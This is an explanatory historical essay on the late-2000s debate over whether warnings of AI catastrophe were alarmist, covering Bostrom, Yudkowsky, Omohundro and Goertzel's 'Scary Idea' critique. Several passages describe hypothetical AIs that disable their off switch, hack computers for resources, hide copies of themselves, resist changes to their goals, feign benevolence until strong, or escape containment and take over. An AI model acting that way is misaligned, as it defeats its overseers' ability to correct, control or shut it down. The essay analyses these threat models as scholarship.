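# Were warnings about AI fear-mongering? The dispute of the late 2000s

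## What was being said about AI danger before 2010

In the second half of the 2000s, a small group of writers warned the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end human history. Most of them worked in or around either the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Singularity Institute, an American charity founded in 2000, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. AI researchers, engineers, ethicists and other futurists responded to the warnings, often sharply. Some called them baseless. Others thought they resembled religion or drew attention from real problems, or suspected that the people issuing them benefited from doing so.

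People now tend to use "fear-mongering" to mean raising more alarm than the evidence supports, often implying that the speaker gains by it. Critics at the time mostly used other words, such as "alarmist", "doom-mongering", "Rapture" and "Scary Idea". Many of them also had a different target, the optimistic forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to make people nearly immortal.

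### Where the idea came from

Warnings about AI before 2010 drew on an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in the mid-1960s. He imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this process the *intelligence explosion*, and he was hopeful about it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would do so before the century ended. He acknowledged the danger in a single proviso. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell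 them how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. To make the deadline definite, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would stop working there. The word is now used loosely for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. He listed human extinction as "one possibility" and was not sure that it was the worst.

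Vinge also gave reasons for doubting that people could keep such a machine in a box. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" for them that happened to set him free. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, since rules strict enough to be safe would leave it weaker than a rival without them, and competition would favour the rival. He expected the same competition to defeat any legal ban. These are arguments from analogy, and he admitted that his picture of what would follow the Singularity was based on analogy too.

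Wired magazine brought the worry to a much larger readership in April 2000, when it published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy was an unlikely author for it, since he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he took pains to explain that he was no Luddite. His unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and was given part of a forthcoming book that described a utopia in which humans merged with robots. After reading it, Joy concluded that Kurzweil must be understating the danger.

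Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) because all three could produce things that copy themselves and multiply out of control, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required scarce materials and large facilities, but knowledge alone might be enough for the new technologies, so small groups could do enormous harm. He judged that computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that a self-copying robot species would then be only a small step away. For the overall odds, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, an optimist, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of survival. Joy's remedy was *relinquishment*, which meant giving up certain lines of research, as the United States had given up biological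 weapons.

Joy's argument about robotics is weaker than its reputation. He had watched computer hardware improve for decades and could extrapolate that with some authority. But his remarks on software undercut his argument, because he said he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine and that the programs he knew were fragile. He relied on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for the step from fast chips to a rival species. Kurzweil did not deny the dangers, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he replied that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

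Two years later, Bostrom (2002) gave the subject its central term, *existential risk*. *Existential Risks* sorted risks by how many people they threaten, how badly, and with what probability. An existential risk threatens everyone, and would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom listed possible causes of sudden extinction in rough order of likelihood, and "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth. His one-paragraph entry gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Third on the list was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody will switch it off. Bostrom knew some readers would find that entry far-fetched and defended including it, but a working engineer might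 understandably have stopped reading there.

Bostrom also judged risks by what people knew at the time, an idea that is central to much of the later dispute. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, because at the time there was some subjective probability of disaster and people have to act on what they know. By that standard, someone can be right to warn about something that could never have happened. A critic who asks for evidence that a danger is real is applying a different test from someone who replies that nobody can rule it out. Bostrom seems to have expected the charge of alarmism, since he assured readers that his purpose was not "to wallow in gloom and doom".

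### Two messages under one name

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did more than any other book to make the word "Singularity" famous. Kurzweil argued that information technologies improve exponentially, and predicted that this trend would lead to human-level AI, a merger of people with their machines, and vastly longer lives. He saw the Singularity as the result of steadily accelerating technology, and thought it would be very good on balance.

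The Singularity Institute used the same word for a different claim. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set it out briefly with Shulman and four others in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). They did not know when an intelligence explosion would come, and did not see it as their job to predict whether it would go well. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster chips alone would not solve it. They had in mind *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, as opposed to a program that only plays chess.

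They argued that an AI will tend to pursue some goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw material, which humans also need to live. An AI powerful enough to take these resources would therefore threaten human life even if it bore people no ill will, unless its goals happened to include keeping them alive. Yudkowsky and his co-authors added that an unsafe machine might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it was strong, so that its makers would not destroy it before it reached its goal. If so, good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence that it was safe. The later term for such a machine is *rogue AI*, a system that its makers cannot stop from acting against their intentions. The worst case was a *hard takeoff*, an intelligence explosion over hours to months, too fast for people to react.

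So AI would be dangerous by default unless somebody designed it to be safe. Yudkowsky used the term *Friendly AI* for a machine whose goals reliably stay good for humans, even while it rewrites itself. This put the Institute at odds with both Joy and Kurzweil. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted people to build AI, but carefully, and they rejected Joy's proposed restrictions, partly because they expected the benefits of AI to be as large as the risks and partly because they doubted that anyone could enforce a treaty against it.

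The difference matters for judging the critics. Evidence that some technology has stopped improving counts against Kurzweil's curves but hardly affects a claim about what a self-improving AI would do if somebody built one. If 2030 passes without superhuman machines, Vinge will have been wrong about the date, but the Institute's conditional claim will be unaffected. A critic who thought machine intelligence impossible in principle had an objection to both the forecasts and the conditional claim.

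Even sympathetic readers could mistake the mood of the Institute's circle for optimism. In the comments on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a 2006 post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, a reader with some experience of the circle described most of its members as enthusiastic and optimistic. Michael Anissimov, who belonged to it, was baffled. He replied that everyone was "horribly afraid" of disaster and that they spent much of their time arguing that things were more likely to go wrong than right. His description is much stronger than the Institute's 2010 paper, in which most of the verbs are "could" and "might".

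### How the warnings reached the public

The Institute's main public forum was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference it founded with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first took place at Stanford University in May 2006. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, shared a press release that listed the university's Symbolic Systems Program as a joint host. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a blogger who had worked with the organisers and counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. Later Summits were probably smaller, since MIRI's page on the whole series, *Singularity Summit*, gives the usual attendance as "over 800".

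At Stanford that day, Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risk, and Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion. The other speakers included Kurzweil, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, and Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The blog post *short attention span theater* (2006) records that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers. Yudkowsky's warning could be right even if Hofstadter's objection to that prediction was correct. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006) counted Hofstadter among the "less hostile" sceptics.

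At later Summits, Kurzweil's message tended to crowd out the Institute's, even though the Institute's own event was the venue. MIRI lists fifteen recordings from the 2008 Summit in San Jose, and none has risk, danger or Friendly AI in its title. Wood (2008) wrote enthusiastically about that Summit in *The Singularity will go mainstream*. The dissenter in his account is the science journalist John Horgan, who cited fusion power, gene therapy and the "war on cancer" as fields where progress had been flat, and scolded believers for rhetoric better suited to religion. Horgan, too, was criticizing the optimists. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that the master of ceremonies at the 2009 Summit in New York introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there.

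The organisation behind all this was tiny. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the charity's tax filings, found that three donors gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from Thiel, and that the Summit that year cost about $102,000. The outsider eventually decided to donate, so this was not a hostile audit. The Summits were free until 2008 and first made a surplus in 2010. Staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that total expenses were around $500,000 a year and Yudkowsky's salary was about $80,000. The same charity's expenses in 2024 were $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

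AI danger was also discussed in a more academic setting, the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) lists 21 talks, on subjects including nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, asteroids, influenza, engineered viruses, climate change and the eventual death of the universe. Only one was specifically about AI, Yudkowsky's "(Artificial) Intelligence: The Wild Card". Two other talks were about prophecy itself and contained some of the sceptics' best material. James Hughes described the mental habits that secular visions of heaven or doom share with religious ones, and Steve Rayner asked what social conditions make catastrophe believable.

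Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote up the meeting a few days later in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (Sandberg 2008). He reported that superintelligence was among the top worries, along with biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons and things nobody had yet thought of. He described all of these risks as improbable for now but likely to grow. He noted that almost all the disagreements were about probability, and that nobody there took physics disasters seriously. The same year, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in that book became the standard statement of the warning.

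Newspaper readers had already encountered more dramatic predictions about AI. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would come to dominate people within decades. Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humans would fight over whether to create godlike machines, and that billions would die. Neither man spoke for Bostrom or the Institute, but an editor or computer scientist who came across Yudkowsky in 2008 would probably have grouped him with them.

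### What AI could do in 2008

Very little in the AI of 2008 looked like the beginning of a threat. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford, had won a race across the desert in 2005. At the 2008 Summit, where the organizers had every reason to show the field at its best, Wood saw a video of a sociable robot called Leonardo that could keep track of what people near it believed, including when they were wrong. Ben Goertzel, then the Institute's director of research, presented a system that would first be used to teach virtual dogs to dance. Virtual scientists were several steps further on. A manager at IBM said that his laboratory had simulated a rat's brain at a tenth of natural speed and expected to run a whole human brain at full speed by 2018, which did not happen. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological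 Singularity*, still treated driverless cars and machine translation as things to watch over the next few years.

Earlier forecasts also gave people reason to doubt the warnings. The founders of the field had badly underestimated its difficulty when they first met at Dartmouth College in 1956. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century had not been built. In 1993 Vinge himself quoted the jibe that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. Yudkowsky and his co-authors conceded most of this, writing that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI, so nobody could be confident of getting one in the next few decades. They replied that past failures don't show that success will never come, and that with stakes this high it was prudent to prepare for an earlier date. This was reasonable, but hard to accept for researchers whose programs still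 failed at tasks as simple as recognising a chair, and scepticism was the usual view among people who built these systems. When the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on such worries in 2008–09, it was responding to a concern that came largely from outside the field.

### Four questions in one charge

To call somebody a fear-monger is to make several accusations at once, and they can be true or false separately.

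1. *Was the claim supported?* This concerns the argument that a self-improving AI would be dangerous by default, and it depends partly on whose test applies: the critic's demand for evidence of a real danger, or Bostrom's rule that a danger counts until somebody can exclude it.
2. *Did the tone fit the evidence?* A sound argument can still come with too much certainty or too much drama. "Could cause human extinction" and "more likely to go wrong than right" are different claims, and people in the same small circle made both.
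3. *Did the speakers gain by the alarm?* Joy thought that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". The Institute did live on donations from people who took those dangers seriously, though on about half a million dollars a year.
4. *Did the alarm do harm?* Frightening people about machines might damage the standing of science, starve useful research or push nearer problems out of view. A warning can do that even if it is true and the person giving it is sincere.

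## The argument that AGI would probably end humanity, and Goertzel's objection

In 2010, three main texts set out the argument behind the Singularity Institute's warning. The longest was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted two years before the book came out. The second, *The basic AI drives* by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), explained why a machine with a harmless goal might still do harm. The third was the Institute's own short summary, by Yudkowsky and colleagues.

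Between them, these writers made three claims. A machine can be extremely intelligent without caring about people. It will usually have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its goals are. And it is very hard to write down a goal that includes everything people value. If all three claims are true and somebody builds a machine too powerful to stop, people are in serious danger, even if the machine is neither conscious nor angry.

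### Minds unlike human minds

Yudkowsky's chapter begins with the mistake of expecting nonhuman minds to work like human ones. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because all human brains share much the same design. Yudkowsky's example of the mistake is the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably never considered why a giant insect would be attracted to a human.

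People can sincerely agree that an AI would be nothing like a person and still picture it as one. Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil in which subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many things at once, but retold stories as if God attended to one thing at a time. Another group did the same, to a lesser degree, with stories about an all-seeing supercomputer called Uncomp.

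Yudkowsky suggested picturing a map of all possible minds, on which the human race takes up a tiny circle. Two AI designs could differ more than a person differs from a petunia. In a 2008 blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he added that the map contains a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property". If so, nobody can assume that a very intelligent machine will also be kind.

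We can't infer how likely engineers are to build a certain kind of mind from the fact that it is possible. Engineers start from existing designs and work towards something they want, rather than picking from all possible designs at random. The wide range of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that a machine will be kind, but we can't use it to work out the odds of an unkind one without knowing how likely each kind of mind is to be built.

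### A chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro used chess as his example of a goal that looks harmless. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a version of the paper on Omohundro's website, the roboticist Ron Arkin had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might be wishing he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro told them that even chess robots could be harmful.

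Suppose a robot rates every course of action by how many good games of chess it can expect to play as a result. To use made-up numbers, it has a thousand games ahead of it, and there is a one-in-ten chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 900 games. If it spends the time of one game disabling the switch, it can expect 999, so it disables the switch. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike its owner to do this, because it counts only chess games and gives no weight to the owner's wishes.

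By the same calculation, the robot benefits from more computing power, because it plays better chess when it can look further ahead. If breaking into other people's computers is the easiest way to get that power, and its goal doesn't penalise breaking in, the robot will do it. A copy of itself on another machine is also useful in case the original is switched off. The owner could subtract points for touching the switch, but the robot would still gain by hiding a copy or talking the owner out of pressing it.

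The robot also has a reason to protect the goal itself. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro imagined someone trying to make the robot care about checkers as well. The robot would resist, because the change would lead to less chess. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, but he thought they were rare and artificial. He called these tendencies *drives* and expected them to appear for almost any goal unless the designers deliberately counteracted them.

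Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a Dutch research project, contains the obvious objection to Omohundro's argument. A chess program searches through chess positions, and its goal has no meaning outside them. A faster computer would let it examine more moves, but it still wouldn't try to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because unplugging isn't a chess move. This is true of Deep Blue and of every other chess program that existed in 2008. Omohundro invited the confusion by choosing chess as his example, but his robot has a model of the world that includes its own off switch, and it can plan over anything in that model. By definition an AGI would have such a model, so the objection shows only that his argument doesn't apply to ordinary software.

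Omohundro seems to have been surprised by how angry the argument made people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced it to a single conditional about a chess-playing machine, which can't play chess if someone turns it off, and wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. He had expected listeners to work out how to design such systems safely, but videos of his older lectures show red-faced people standing up to shout at him.

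A robot that guards its off switch is only a nuisance, so to argue that AGI would cause human extinction, Yudkowsky and his co-authors relied on their point about competition for resources and assumed a superintelligence with access to data networks and robots. They dismissed as science fiction the idea that machines would come to resent their low status and rebel. In the best-known line of his chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

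### The trouble with writing down a better goal

It would be hard to fix this by giving the machine a better goal. The owner of the chess robot could add rules against burglary, fraud and frightening the neighbours, but would find that many more were needed. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought human values were extremely complicated, and that people cannot see the complexity by looking inward. A fixed list of values would also go out of date. They suggested that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

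They compared a well-designed AI to Gandhi. If you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. In the same way, an AI that cares about people should keep caring about them while it rewrites itself. Omohundro's point about checkers follows the same reasoning, but here the goal being preserved is a good one. The first version matters so much because a machine with a bad goal would also refuse a change that made it good. The Institute thought a solution might involve a machine that learns what people value by watching them, asking them questions and scanning their brains.

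Yudkowsky's main fear was that researchers would think they had solved this problem when they hadn't. He thought researchers who didn't know how to build a friendly AI were safe enough as long as they recognized that. But he imagined them combining algorithms that work, without any deep understanding of how the combination works, and hoping the result would be friendly. He compared this to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but not why their recipe should produce it.

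### How strongly each text puts it

Omohundro worded his argument most strongly. In his opening he called the chess robot dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully". He wrote that a carelessly built one *will*, not might, fight any attempt to switch it off and try to hack other computers. But he concluded only that intelligent systems need careful design.

Yudkowsky's wording was more conditional. He wrote that the mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly "implies an obvious path to global catastrophe", but he did not predict that the catastrophe would happen. In the same chapter, he criticized both confident optimists and confident pessimists for what he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the error of supposing that because a powerful intelligence could do something, it will.

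The Institute's summary was more cautious still, stating that human survival "would become unlikely" if superintelligent machines found uses for the world's energy that served their goals better than keeping people alive. Another version of the summary by Yudkowsky and colleagues described the aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, "should such an event eventually occur".

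All these sentences are weaker than the claim that AGI would probably kill everyone. Goertzel set out to attack that claim, which people around the Institute made in conversation and in blog comments.

### Goertzel's reconstruction

Ben Goertzel was already familiar with the argument. He had co-edited the conference volume that contained Omohundro's paper, and the Singularity Institute had helped fund the start of OpenCog, his open-source project to build an AGI. He had also been the Institute's director of research, although by his own account the only research he directed there was OpenCog. He was still an adviser to the Institute on 29 October 2010, when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), explaining where he disagreed. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published the essay.

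Goertzel agreed that AGI was an existential risk and that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the claim that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI, without a design for a provably safe one, is "highly likely" to bring about the end of the human race. He called this the Scary Idea. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for it, so he constructed one himself from four premises:

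1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human-like values would probably soon drift into something with little respect for ours.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

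Goertzel thought this made sense if you accepted the premises. He found the first one reasonably plausible and doubted the rest.

Many of the replies appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality where Yudkowsky was the leading writer. In the thread on Goertzel's essay, one reader found it odd that he claimed to have had to build the argument himself, since his version matched what the reader had been seeing on the site all along. Others looked for a single document that set out the argument. Somebody suggested Yudkowsky's chapter, but another reader found 44 pages with no index and couldn't see anything much like the argument Goertzel had asked for. After a couple of days, that reader concluded that no such document existed. When one supporter offered a set of links instead, someone replied that most people wouldn't read them all and would then be declared unfit to judge.

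Goertzel described the usual conversation in a comment. He would ask why his system would kill everyone, and be told that the argument was complex but that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. When he said he had read it, he was told that nobody had found the time to spell the argument out. He was right on this point. An organisation that tells a research field it will probably kill everybody should be able to show that field the argument in a few pages, with a probability for each step, even if the pieces were already in print and a patient reader could fit them together, as Goertzel had.

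### Premise by premise

On the first premise, Goertzel wondered whether great intelligence might tend to bring "a sense of connectedness with the universe", which would discourage a machine from squashing other beings. He wasn't confident of this or of the opposite.

A LessWrong reader defended a more hard-headed version of the idea, arguing that an AGI that wiped people out would lose the gains from a very long period of cooperation, so a really intelligent one would cooperate. Someone else cited the economic principle of *comparative advantage*, which says that even a party who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. The best reply in the thread was that the principle assumes you can't turn your trading partner into something more useful. People don't trade with bacteria, and a machine that could make better use of the atoms in a human body would gain more by taking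 them than by trading.

That reply is convincing, and the Institute's side was right that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But the premise is about a mind picked at random, and nobody was proposing to build one. Even if the premise is true, we can infer little from it about a machine that people have designed, trained and corrected for years.

Goertzel thought the second premise was wrong. Human values have changed over the centuries and take many forms, and he expected them to go on changing alongside AGI without falling apart. One reader replied that he had misdescribed the worry, which was that human values would be hard to get into the machine in the first place, and that most AGI programmers seemed to underestimate their complexity and go for "hacky" solutions. That version of the worry is much closer to what the Institute had written. Goertzel also weakened his own objection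 later in the essay, where he called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and said that people grasp it mostly without being able to put it into words, which is a reason to expect that building it into a machine would be hard.

Goertzel had a good answer, which was that people might be able to teach an AGI values that are too vague to write down. He expected them to do this by spending time with it. The Institute's suggestion of a machine that learns by observing people and asking questions is similar. The replies corrected Goertzel's account of the premise, but nobody showed whether an AGI would pick up human values by spending time with people.

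On the third premise, Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. The fourth premise depends on how suddenly AI could improve itself, which was a separate dispute.

Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was. He thought the odds would depend on features of AGI systems that people would discover by experimenting with early ones. His opponents on LessWrong answered from their experience of writing software. Programs almost always have bugs in the parts that nobody has tested, so if nobody can safely test whether a self-improving AGI will spare humanity, they argued, there will probably be a bug there too. The comparison is a good reason to expect some flaw, but it doesn't show that the flaw will be fatal, because most bugs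 are not. It also applies only if nobody can fix the program after running it. When improvement comes slowly, people can find and correct bugs. The fourth premise therefore depends on the third, and a reader who doubts a hard takeoff has little reason to accept either.

### From possible to likely

Goertzel anticipated the reply that the Scary Idea might be true even though nobody had proved it. "Pointing out that something scary is possible", he wrote, is very different from having an argument that it is likely. As an example of something possible, he suggested that aliens might be watching, waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat us. Nobody can rule this out or put meaningful odds on it.

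This is the best point in the essay. The three texts establish that unkind minds are possible, that a planner with a simple goal has reasons to resist shutdown unless somebody designs it otherwise, and that good goals are hard to write down. All of this can be true whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 90 percent. Choosing between those figures would take evidence about how people will build AGI and how much warning they will get. Yudkowsky's own warning against moving from "could" to "will" applies to his supporters here.

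But Goertzel did not show that the danger was small. He said he couldn't estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, or of a good outcome after one. The comparison with aliens is also poor, because nobody was trying to build aliens, while Goertzel and others were trying to build AGI. His essay does show that the Institute's circle was not justified in calling disaster "highly likely". Under the rule Bostrom had proposed in 2002, that people must take a danger seriously until someone can exclude it, there was still enough reason for precautions, though not enough to tell a researcher that he was about to kill everyone.

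Goertzel was closer to his opponents than the title of his essay suggests. He was much more worried about "nasty humans" getting hold of early AGI systems than about a hard takeoff, but he also saw a real risk that such people would hastily build a superhuman AGI that then did bad things "of its own volition". He insisted that this was different from the Scary Idea. A LessWrong reader asked whether it really was. The question is fair, because a hastily built machine that does terrible things of its own accord is very close to what the Institute was warning about.

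Goertzel also claimed that Bostrom, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson all knew the Institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. One LessWrong reader asked for a source for the claim about Bostrom. The doubt was reasonable, since Bostrom later said that superintelligent systems whose goals conflict with human ethics are intrinsically dangerous unless people take extreme measures, which is close to the Scary Idea.

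### Proof or experiment

Goertzel also doubted that anybody could build a "provably safe" AGI. Any proof would rest on current physics, and physicists revise their theories. It would also need an exact definition of safety, and nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea into mathematics. He considered *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal for getting human values into an AI, great science fiction but "incredibly infeasible". The closest thing to a provably safe system he knew of was his own design, GOLEM, which needed far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected that a general intelligence running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

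The first of these objections doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who never hoped to guarantee outcomes. They wanted assurance about what an AI was trying to do, strong enough to survive a million changes to its own code. They gave the example of Deep Blue. Nobody could prove by inspecting it that it would beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but an inspection might show that it was searching for winning positions and not losing ones. Yudkowsky's chapter makes a similar point about bridges. An engineer can't say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will hold a thirty-ton truck, but can design a particular bridge that will.

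The other two objections are harder to answer. Proving that a machine is pursuing some goal is not much use if nobody can write down the right goal, and the Institute had no practical AGI design to prove anything about. Goertzel noted that its research group wasn't trying to do any practical AGI work.

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would use the results to develop a theory, and humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause, or build what he called an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong.

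On LessWrong, the main objection was that testing might itself be the dangerous part, since a system capable of a hard takeoff could have one in the laboratory. A sceptic replied that engineers who can build an intelligent machine should also be able to build a test rig that contains it. He or she added that while the careful team was still looking for its proof, another would finish a machine without one. Somebody else suggested that too little rigour ensures disaster, but that too much ensures that a less careful project finishes first. Probably the most sensible contribution came from a participant who pointed out that there are many options between hoping for the best and waiting for a complete proof, and complained that AI researchers seemed to publish everything and take no precautions.

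Another objection is harder for Goertzel to answer. The Institute's summary warned that an unsafe machine might behave well until it was strong, in which case an artificial toddler would not reveal the danger. Researchers could study weak systems for years, develop a theory of their ethics and be wrong about the powerful ones. Experiments could still be useful, but some would have to test whether the machine was only pretending to be safe.

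In 2012, after the thread had died down, Goertzel debated the argument again in a published dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Institute.

### The Holocaust and the grandmother

The behaviour of the Institute's sympathisers pushed Goertzel into writing. When he posted about his current AGI project, many commenters said they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection with the Institute, but he said that a whole group of others had sent him similar messages, some privately. One of the Institute's donors, playing devil's advocate in the LessWrong thread, argued that the evidence was not good enough to justify giving people nightmares, asking them for most of their money or leaving Holocaust comparisons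 on researchers' blogs.

Goertzel thought the Scary Idea would do harm if it spread, and was glad that only a small group of futurists believed it. Many people die every day, and he expected AGI to help cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. He jokingly returned the insult, saying that people are "killing my grandma" if they hold back beneficial AGI because of speculative worries.

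The joke contains a serious argument: if AGI would save lives, delaying it lets people die. But Goertzel's premise was as speculative as the one he was attacking, since in 2010 nobody could show that AGI was near enough to save anyone's grandmother, or that it would kill her. He also wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he, Bill Joy or anybody else said. If so, the warnings are unlikely to have delayed many cures. The harm he could document was smaller and more personal, in that strangers were accusing him of mass murder based on an argument that nobody had written out for him.

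### The same complaint in 2025

The argument did eventually get numbered premises, and by 2016 Yudkowsky was asking the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. The first two had names by then. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that a machine can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, and *instrumental convergence* is Omohundro's point that machines with very different goals would all try to acquire resources. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to say whether he agreed.

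In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no "could" in it. Three founders of the AI company Mechanize replied that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Like Goertzel, they had critics who said their work would destroy the world, and they too began by complaining that they had no standard argument to respond to. They treated the book as the closest thing to one.

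Barnett and his co-authors made a different complaint from Goertzel's. Goertzel couldn't find the argument, whereas they had it and objected that no observation could count against it. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence, but they wanted the theory to make predictions about weaker systems that people could check. They accused Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining every new result after the fact. For example, the two discounted friendly behaviour in AI systems because developers had trained the systems until they behaved that way. Barnett and his colleagues answered that you could just as easily suspect a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

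The cookie example is less persuasive than it looks. People trust a co-worker because they know a great deal about human beings, and the two sides disagree about how much of that knowledge applies to an AI. The stronger criticism is that no behaviour can count against the theory if kind behaviour shows nothing and unkind behaviour confirms the danger.

Barnett and colleagues' second argument was about how developers train these systems. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared training with evolution, which produced a love of ice cream that nobody could have foreseen from the process. Barnett and colleagues replied that evolution can only adjust genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network, much as an upbringing shapes a brain. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too. They added that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5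 had become far easier to control because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is essentially Goertzel's 2010 plan, and they claimed it had worked.

In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that developers don't set all those connections by hand. They choose a simple scoring rule and an automatic procedure for applying it, which together are short enough to fit into a genome, and then see what results. Another doubted that an AI's preferences needed to be alien, since a single human with superhuman power would be frightening enough. Others defended arguments from theory, saying that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a weaker system, critics dismiss the test as a toy.

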